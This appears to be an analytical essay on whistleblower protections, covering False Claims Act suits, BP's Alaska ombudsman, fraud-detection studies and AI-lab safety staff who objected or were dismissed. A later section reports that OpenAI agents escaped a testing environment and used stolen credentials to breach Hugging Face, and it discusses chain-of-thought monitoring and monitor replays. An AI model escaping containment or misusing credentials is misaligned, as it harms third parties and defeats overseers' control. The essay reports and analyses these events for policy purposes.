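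In 2011 the Interior Department reported that Abbott's allegations of false submissions were "unfounded" and that it had no grounds for stopping the Atlantis platform. In *Abbott v. BP Exploration & Production* (2017), appeals judge Haynes treated the decision to let Atlantis continue as "strong evidence" that the missing paperwork was not material. Abbott lost even though an Interior official had testified that the department would not have approved Atlantis without BP's certificates of compliance. The trial judge had been much harsher, writing that Abbott and Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that joined the suit, "knew nothing, discovered nothing, and distorted what the government already knew," according to Bradley's *False Claims Act 2017 Year in Review* (2018).

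The government investigated Abbott's claims, which happens for few objectors. If the department was right, BP had nothing to correct, so the case is poor evidence that the law fails people with valid warnings. Abbott and Food & Water Watch also sued under the law on offshore drilling. The court rejected those claims because an oil spill could harm anyone who lived near the Gulf or used it, and the plaintiffs had shown no injury particular to themselves.

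The materiality rule makes sense for a law about fraud, since a government that knows the facts and pays anyway has not been deceived. In 2017 the court that heard Abbott's appeal also threw out a $663 million judgment over unapproved design changes to highway guardrails (Webber 2017, *Fifth Circuit Relies on Escobar in Vacating $663 Million FCA Judgment*). But the rule is a bad fit for safety warnings, because an insider is most useful when the regulator has misjudged a danger, and a regulator that has misjudged a danger is likely to have kept approving the product. Some suits fail for reasons unrelated to the facts, like Mark Radcliffe's against Purdue, which a release blocked.

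### What studies of rewards have found

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposes fraud at large companies. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed suits that looked frivolous or involved small or foreign companies, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read roughly 800 news articles on each. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent).

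Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and qui tam rewards are therefore more likely, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after the study adjusted for other differences between industries. The study found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect, although its data covered only about two years after the act passed. Rewards seem to have led more employees to come forward than legal protection did.

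Even so, in 82 percent of cases with a named employee, the employee alleged being fired, quitting under duress or being given significantly different duties. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) identified 42 whistleblowers with the Justice Department's help, from 17 cases that had recovered more than $6 billion. They interviewed 26, of whom 22 were insiders (Bankhead, 2010). Eighteen of the 22 had first tried to fix the problem inside the company (HealthDay, *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows*). *Why Pharma Whistleblowers Are A Harried Lot* (Medicare Compliance & Reimbursement, 2010) reported that 82 percent had come under pressure from their companies. Most said money had not been their main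 motive (Emery, 2010, *Money not major incentive for whistle-blowers*), though people who have just received a large reward might be expected to say so.

*New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), a Drug and Device Law Blog post by lawyers who defend drug companies, objected that all 26 whistleblowers in the study had won and that it did not include "even an unsuccessful whistleblower." The lawyers were right that such a sample cannot show what usually happens. It probably makes whistleblowing look more rewarding than it is, because it leaves out people like Krahling and Wlochowski.

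A much larger study avoids this problem. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used more than 5,000 qui tam suits filed from 1994 to 2012, whether or not they succeeded. It tested the objection that rewards attract meritless claims and tempt employees to bypass their own companies. Three appeals-court rulings in that period made suing more lucrative, but only in the districts those courts covered. The study compared the change in those districts with the change elsewhere, a method known as difference-in-differences.

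After the rulings, whistleblowers in the affected districts filed 6.9 percent more suits, and employees were no less likely to have complained internally first. The extra suits don't seem to have been weak. The government should have discarded weak suits quickly, but it spent 36.5 percent longer on the average investigation. The shares of suits that it joined and that ended in settlement also each rose by about 3 percent. A company might settle a weak claim to save legal costs, but that doesn't explain why the government joined a larger share of suits. In an earlier draft of their study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) had also found that rewards helped to detect fraud without increasing frivolous suits. The objection may still hold for much larger rewards than the rulings produced.

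Dey and colleagues pointed out that the older study's figure of 82 percent rested on only 17 people. In their own sample, whistleblowers reported no retaliation in only 21 percent of cases, and companies had fired more than a third of them. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, in which they had reason to allege retaliation. According to the same lawsuits, companies opened an internal investigation in 6 percent of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent.

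Compared with similar colleagues, whistleblowers lost about $6,500 a year in income over the long term. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover 21 years of such losses. But the researchers measured income by the median for each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a salary but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing. Rewards also varied hugely. Steinke's $68 million was 487 times the average reward, so the average would be the same if one whistleblower in 487 received that much and the rest got nothing.

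Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments under the Act reached $6.8 billion, of which $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits and $5.7 billion involved healthcare, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026) reports that suits the government had declined to join accounted for $2.3 billion. The $6.8 billion total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that is still under appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026).

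The system's legal basis is not entirely secure. On 1 September 2026, an appeals court overturned a Florida judge's ruling that qui tam suits were unconstitutional, according to Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026). The appeals court left other constitutional objections undecided, and lawyers expect an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*.

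### BP's ombudsman

After the Prudhoe Bay spill of March 2006, Robert Malone, who ran BP's American business, set up an ombudsman's office to investigate workers' concerns. Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, headed it. By February 2010 the office had registered 202 concerns, 112 of them from Alaska, according to Leopold's *BP's Ombudsman Gave Congress Wrong Information*. The largest Alaskan category, with 35 concerns, was harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination. Another 25 were about personal safety and 20 about process safety. The office had 57 investigations open. These figures do not include the number of concerns the office upheld.

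The office helped change some things. In 2009 Prudhoe Bay employees worked shifts of more than 16 hours 200 to 400 times a month, although BP's own studies had found that such hours could impair judgement. Sporkin wrote that BP had limited overtime because of the concerns his office received, according to Truthout's *BP's Other Ticking Time Bomb*. But Marc Kovac, the BP mechanic who had called the Environmental Protection Agency in 2004, said that workers had complained for more than a decade and that BP acted only when it feared they would go public.

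Sporkin's best example was a high-pressure gas line that ran close to workers' housing. In a letter prepared for a congressional committee, he wrote that a worker had raised the problem in the summer of 2008 and that BP had responded with extraordinary effort. In fact, Stuart Sneed, the pipeline technician, had reported the line in late 2005, before the office existed, and had lost his job in 2007. Paul Flaherty, the investigator Sneed told, checked on BP's progress about every six months and found little.

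Flaherty took the matter to Sporkin in 2008, and they classed it as a potential imminent danger. Flaherty said Malone then took it seriously. BP tested the line by other methods, repaired several places, and cleaned and inspected it from the inside in 2009. Flaherty thought serious risks might have remained without Sporkin's support. So the ombudsman probably got the line repaired, but about three years after the warning, and Sneed was still out of work.

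Workers' trust in the office was low by 2010. Employees of Acuren, Sneed's former employer, told Leopold that the office had let their cases languish, and one said it was doing nothing about at least 18 legitimate concerns. They also alleged that someone in the office had given BP and Acuren a spreadsheet of complaints, and that an Acuren manager had used it to work out who had complained. The office investigated the alleged leak itself and found no merit in the allegation. An outside inquiry would have been more convincing. Flaherty, who had worked with the office since 2008, broke with it that August and wrote that such programmes "require complete independence."

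BP paid for the ombudsman's office and could end it. Malone retired unexpectedly in early 2009, partly because he disagreed with senior executives over his support for the ombudsman, according to two BP officials in Alaska. Jeanne Pascal, the Environmental Protection Agency lawyer, said BP's main aim in talks with the agency in February 2010 was to replace the office with a BP employee. BP had extended the contract to June 2011 and said in 2010 that it had not decided whether to extend it again. Meanwhile, it planned to strengthen its internal programme for employees' concerns.

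### Hotlines and the meaning of a rising count

A company that receives more internal complaints may have more problems, or employees who are more willing to report them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from a firm that provides reporting systems. They measured how actively a company used its system by how many employees reported, how much information they gave and how often managers followed up.

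Companies that used their internal whistleblowing systems more had less legal trouble later. A rise of one standard deviation in use, roughly the gap between a typical company and a fairly active one, was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 percent less paid in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) interprets a large number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

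Internal reporting may reduce legal costs, but good management could also produce both the reports and the lower costs. The researchers, as quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*, found that fast-growing companies and those with weak governance or weak internal controls used their reporting systems less. Such companies might face more lawsuits with or without a hotline. Lawsuits are also a rough guide to safety, and lower legal costs don't show what happened to the employees who reported.

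Reports through Boeing's Speak Up portal rose 500 percent in early 2024, which could be good news by Stubben and Welch's reasoning. Their measure also includes follow-up by managers, which a count of reports leaves out. Judging the portal would require knowing how many reports led to a repair or a changed procedure, how long those changes took, and whether the people who filed reports later had worse reviews than their colleagues.

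### Chuck Hamel, the union, the press and Congress

Chuck Hamel was an oil trader who began passing warnings from oil workers in Alaska to officials, Congress and BP. In 1999, six senior employees of the company that ran the Trans-Alaska pipeline turned to him after the company failed to act on their warnings. They wrote to BP's chief executive, John Browne, and three members of Congress about falsified inspection records and an imminent threat to life. In 2005 Hamel gave the Environmental Protection Agency information about corrosion at Prudhoe Bay, which prompted a criminal investigation, according to *BP* (2006), by the campaign group Oil Change International. He also wrote to a BP director in June 2006, two months before corrosion forced the company to shut down much of the oilfield.

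A go-between such as Hamel can hide who is complaining, and BP could not fire him. But it could dismiss his warnings, which did not prevent the 2006 spills. Investigations he prompted had already made BP and other companies spend $1 billion on safety improvements, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Oil Change International cited. If that is correct, he brought about more change than any other channel in Alaska. However, Oil Change International is a critic of the oil industry, and one of its bloggers had helped report the 1999 warnings.

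Marc Kovac, a United Steelworkers steward, criticised BP under his own name. He told Truthout that he was "taking a big risk" and that other union members kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. Yet he still worked for BP in 2010, six years after he first called the Environmental Protection Agency. Sneed, who worked for a contractor, had lost his job. Kovac's union post may have protected him, but the two men also had different employers, which may explain the difference. Two cases are too few to tell.

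Kovac kept his job but had less success getting equipment replaced. He had helped write the 2001 review that called for new gas detectors, but people inside BP told ProPublica (2010) that replacing all the fire and gas detection systems could take almost 20 more years at the rate BP was then spending.

The press matters more in large cases. Journalists exposed 13 percent of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, but 24 percent when the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed. Some of the cases credited to journalists may have begun with anonymous tips from employees. The researchers credit a newspaper with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, because it reported the problems before Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower, became known.

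After the 2006 spills brought BP national attention, its Alaskan maintenance budget rose to nearly $195 million in 2007, four times the 2004 figure. The press was only one influence, since BP also faced Congress and a criminal case, in which it pleaded guilty in October 2007. But in October 2010 BP still gave 148 of its Alaskan pipelines its worst corrosion rating, which workers said meant that corrosion had eaten through more than 80 percent of the pipe wall. BP replied that the rating did not necessarily mean a current safety risk, and that it immediately lowered the pressure in worrisome lines until it had repaired them.

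Unlike the other outside channels, Congress can demand documents and change the law. Its attention may also have helped David Graham, whom a Senate chairman promised to protect from the FDA. But committees depend heavily on what they are told. Sporkin's letter about the gas line still contained errors when it went to the House Energy Committee, and an investigator there said Sporkin never sent a correction. Legislation is also slow. In 1992 Congress urged the Transportation Department to regulate low-pressure oil pipelines like the ones at Prudhoe Bay. The line that leaked there in 2006 was still exempt, so BP was inspecting it without federal oversight.

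### Which protections helped

The ratings in brackets measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. "Strong" means complete official figures, or a large study with a good comparison. "Moderate" means a large study that could not separate cause from coincidence, or well-documented official action. "Weak" means a few cases or accounts from those involved.

| Protection | Did it protect the person? | Did it change the company's conduct? |
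|---|---|---|
| Laws against retaliation | Seldom through a ruling, more often through a settlement (strong) | No effect found on how often employees exposed fraud (weak) |
| Qui tam rewards | They did not prevent retaliation, but paid some winners far more than they had lost (moderate) | They brought out more well-founded suits (strong), but lasting changes at the companies are uncertain (weak) |
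| Report to a regulator | Unclear from the Merck vaccine case | It led to an inspection and retraining at Merck (moderate) |
| BP's ombudsman | Not Sneed, and other workers alleged leaks (weak) | It helped get a gas line repaired and overtime limited (weak) |
| Hotlines | Not measured | Active use went with fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements (moderate) |
| Union post | Kovac kept his job (weak) | Little change to fire and gas detectors in nine years (weak) |
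| Go-between | Hamel could pass on warnings without naming workers (weak) | Reportedly $1 billion of safety work, but not in time to prevent the 2006 spills (weak) |
| Press | Only if the source stayed anonymous (weak) | More maintenance spending after the 2006 spills, with several possible causes (weak) |
| Congress | Perhaps, while a committee was watching (weak) | It prompted investigations, and extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers after two crashes (moderate) |

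## What has happened to AI safety staff who objected

Investigators who could demand documents reconstructed much of what happened at Boeing, BP, Merck and Purdue. For the AI laboratories, the public evidence is mainly press reports, statements by the people who objected and short replies from their employers. It usually shows what someone objected to and what happened to them afterwards, but rarely whether the objection was the cause.

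### Early cases at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with several colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She replied with conditions for staying at the company. In December Google ended her employment immediately, saying it accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work, but an academic conference published it the next year.

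Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally, then posted an open letter asking OpenAI, which had built the underlying model, to withdraw it. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. CNBC reported on his letters, and within days, about three months after his first warning, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

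In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Silicon UK reported that it was not clear at the time what the two men had allegedly leaked.

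Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that he had sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Office politics may also have contributed. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, five months before the dismissal.

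### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Part of their pay had come in units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's profits, and Vox reported that those who refused to sign could lose units they had already earned.

This gave OpenAI an unusually strong hold over its former staff. Severance pay offered in return for silence is extra money, as it was when Mark Radcliffe signed away his claims against Purdue, but OpenAI was threatening to take back money that people had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

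Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

The threat could have had a large effect even if OpenAI never carried it out. In the invented example, the 100 engineers at first saw only a 5 percent chance of being punished for speaking. For an employee who believes the same penalty is certain, the expected penalty is 20 times as large.

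Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. In August 2024 Charles Grassley, who had chaired the Senate's Vioxx hearing, asked Altman for records of the changes to the agreements and of any employees' requests to make disclosures. He worried that the agreements might stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

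In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI laboratories, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal conduct, were inadequate because many risks from AI are not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and outside experts, and to support open criticism.

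Their last and most contentious request was that companies not punish employees for making confidential information about risks public if other channels failed. A company could reasonably object that this would let each employee decide when to break confidentiality. But without such an exception, a company that ignores a warning can also use confidentiality to keep it from everyone else.

### Pressure to release

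Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products." Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until that September, often had to settle arguments between the commercial team and researchers who put safety first.

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that employees believed OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests, completing them in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Five senators then wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was keeping its public safety commitments, how it measured its progress, and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

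Safety tests are easy to cut short because they come near the end of a project. Suppose a laboratory plans four weeks of tests before a set launch date, and training finishes three weeks late. The laboratory must then either postpone the launch or test for only one week. A tester who asks for the full four weeks appears to be delaying the launch, although the late training caused the delay.

Kokotajlo told Fortune that, by August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within a few months. He had left too and was a critic of the company, so his estimate isn't neutral. People also leave for many reasons, and Leike went to work for a competitor, Anthropic. But if those who worry most about safety are the most likely to leave, fewer people remain to object to the next release, even if the company fires no one.

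OpenAI has also repeatedly broken up its safety teams. It disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. That October it also disbanded a team on readiness for advanced AI, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In early 2026 it disbanded the mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of making AI benefit everyone. It moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist," according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Later in 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI merged safety into its research division, The Next Web reported.

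Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for making safety part of research. He may be right, since safety staff who work beside the people training a model are likely to hear of problems sooner. But they may also report to managers whose job is to finish the model. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke up any of these teams because of an objection, so the reorganisations are weak evidence that it sidelined staff who objected.

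In February 2026 OpenAI was moving computing power and staff from longer-term research to ChatGPT, and several senior researchers left amid disagreements over the company's priorities, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026).

### Dismissals and resignations before the summer of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissal the next month. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false," according to KFGO.

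The two accounts are hard to compare because OpenAI's stated reason has nothing to do with the product, and an executive can raise a sound objection and also mistreat a colleague. To judge whether her objection contributed to the dismissal, an investigator would need to know when the colleague complained, who decided to pursue the complaint, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints about people who supported the launch.

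Two others resigned in the same week in February. A researcher left OpenAI after two years and wrote in *The New York Times* that she had "deep reservations" about its plan for advertisements in ChatGPT, which she said could be used to manipulate people. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February and published a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril," according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). A company can answer or act on the objection to advertising much more easily than a warning as general as Sharma's.

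Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over its dealings with the US military. She objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to weapons that could kill without human authorisation. She later said that OpenAI had made the decision before defining any limits, and that such matters were "too important for deals or announcements to be rushed." PC Gamer reported that Altman had to retreat on part of the plan. Her resignation is only one of several possible reasons.

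Someone who resigns can no longer be fired for speaking out and can choose when to do so. But the company then has one fewer internal critic, and the person who left no longer has access to the information that made their warning worth hearing. We also learn little from a resignation about how the company would have treated the person if they had stayed and kept objecting.

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him in September 2025 for complaining repeatedly that it neglected safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. He had been due to give xAI's leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

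Kim alleges that xAI fired him days before the presentation and that he lost equity as a result. He says he had warned that Grok lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. He is also suing SpaceX and is seeking punitive damages, according to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*.

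These remain allegations. Between Kim's dismissal and the lawsuit, people used Grok to make pictures that digitally undressed others, which caused an international scandal. The scandal makes it more plausible that Grok's safeguards were weak, but it isn't evidence of why xAI dismissed Kim. The timing of the dismissal is better evidence of the motive, although a company might also dismiss someone for poor work shortly before a presentation.

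### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

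Republican state attorneys general accused OpenAI of testing two advanced models without the usual safeguards against dangerous hacking. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI had described as "even more capable," according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

Months earlier, according to *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a group of House Democrats cited the newspaper's account in a letter to Altman.

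If the account is accurate, the executives cited the schedule when asked about safety and did not argue that the monitoring was good enough. That would be suppression if nobody able to change the tests had examined the employees' concern. But the newspaper may have quoted only part of the exchange. The executives might also have asked an engineer to look at the monitoring, or accepted the risk for a few weeks while better tools were being built. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the employees' messages and any analysis that followed.

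The breach also makes the warning look more precise than it was. In the reported account, the employees said that OpenAI was monitoring its models too loosely, not that agents would break into another company. In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with new monitoring systems, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easy test because engineers already know what the monitors need to find. A system that constantly raised the alarm would also pass, so judging the new monitors would require knowing how often they flag harmless behaviour. But the result suggests that the agents left signs that better monitoring could have caught in time, which supports the employees' warning.

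Members of Congress had trouble getting a full account. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security failures. Casar complained that neither company had disclosed enough (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). The House Democrats later wrote that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees' warnings. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded records of the incident and questioned steps OpenAI had reportedly taken to limit independent scrutiny (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*).

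By late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats. The company thus accepted a far longer delay than better monitoring would probably have caused. The pause came after the breach, so it is not evidence that the employees' warning had persuaded anyone.

### The work of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn had been working on how to let outsiders check the company and how to keep its models readable. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

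Korbak and Balesni also studied chain-of-thought monitoring. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. A person or a second program can read these steps and may notice, for example, a plan to use stolen credentials. Monitoring works only if the steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. Training can make them reflect it less accurately, and models with a new design might do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read.

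A laboratory that gives up such a design for safety may fall behind a competitor that adopts it. Balesni was therefore trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. On 1 September, *The Information* published an article about a secret technique behind Astra that had raised concerns. Someone had evidently leaked it, but the three researchers denied doing so.

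### How OpenAI dismissed them

OpenAI dismissed the three between Monday 28 September and 1 October 2026. The three wrote in their letter of 8 October that they had been dismissed the previous week, OpenAI gave the same week in its statement the next day, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him at a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

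OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin, it found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of whether someone leaked. Many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they delete messages that might have proved or disproved a leak, so a company investigating one has some reason to be suspicious.

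In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations they had heard. OpenAI has published few specifics, so the descriptions below of the disputed conduct come mainly from the researchers.

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, the investigation was without precedent, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it |
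| Mikita Balesni | Sharing material with people outside OpenAI while working on the cross-company commitments | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details first |
| Jasmine Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

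The researchers had also heard a rumour that someone had shared a memo meant for the board. They said OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they could not respond to it.

### OpenAI's explanation and what remains disputed

On 9 October OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

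Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also describes them as fighting for visible AI systems and outside access.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for strict rules. Its unreleased techniques are worth a great deal to competitors, *The Information* had just published a secret about one of its main models, and the company can't let every employee decide what outsiders may see. A leak investigation would also explain why the dismissals came only a few weeks after the article.

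The timing also fits the researchers' explanation. METR published its report on the Hugging Face breach in late August, and on 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Managers who disliked this openness would have had a reason to act against the people most involved in it. They could also have been enforcing a real rule, but more harshly because they disliked the work.

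Much depends on whether the rules were clear, as OpenAI says they were. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say that OpenAI was developing them during the investigation, and that conduct considered normal in September became grounds for dismissal a few weeks later. Documents could largely settle this if they showed the written policy in force when each message was sent, any approval from a manager, and how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar material. If OpenAI had only warned those employees, its claim that the researchers' views played no part would be much harder to believe.

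The conduct Wang describes involved an executive's inbox and no outside organisation, so it can't support the claim that OpenAI dismissed all three for talking to METR. But if her description is complete, dismissal seems a severe penalty for an accident she reported at once. OpenAI may have evidence she left out or did not know about.

It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers in the usual sense. None of them is reported to have opposed a particular release, and METR was investigating at OpenAI's own request. But their work made it easier for outsiders to find problems, and harder for OpenAI to adopt some designs that might have helped it compete. An employer that wanted to weaken oversight could do so by removing such people, even if they had never formally complained.

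### The effect on colleagues

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and asked the company to circulate it internally. They wrote that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, had made former colleagues afraid. The evidence for this is the researchers' own testimony, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute. But they had worked closely with these colleagues, and the claim is plausible whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were.

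Employees who don't know which act led to a colleague's dismissal have to avoid everything that might have. A researcher who works with METR can't tell whether Korbak revealed a secret or only talked more freely than a manager liked, so the safest course is to tell METR less. OpenAI may have withheld details to protect the researchers' privacy or its own position in a lawsuit. But it could write a clear rule on contact with outsiders, as the researchers asked, without revealing those details.

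They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors in the company, and to avoid designs that make its models harder to monitor as long as it relies on monitoring for safety. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

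Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't a neutral observer. But his argument doesn't depend on the researchers' innocence, because even if all three had broken important rules, outsiders would still have to rely on OpenAI's account.

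In August, about two months before the dismissals, the Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records and ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. OpenAI says it was punishing breaches of its information rules, which is consistent with that demand, at least on paper.

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about what they called "apparent whistleblowers." They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to continue the pause on the most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

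The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The House members who wrote it were in the minority party, so they could not compel OpenAI to answer.

### The July letter on slowing AI development

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, had published "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace at which AI automates its own development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them, about a third, worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing."

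If OpenAI had dismissed all 394, it would have lost a large number of skilled staff, many of whom its competitors would gladly have hired. It could hardly have claimed that all of them had mishandled secrets. Signing also revealed nothing confidential. Korbak and Balesni could not protect themselves in this way, because their work with outsiders depended on private conversations.

The letter asked governments to act and did not single out a product or a launch date, so the large number of signatures does not show that employees felt free to oppose their own company's decisions. The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, had asked for a change to tests that OpenAI was already running.

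## What protections AI staff have now

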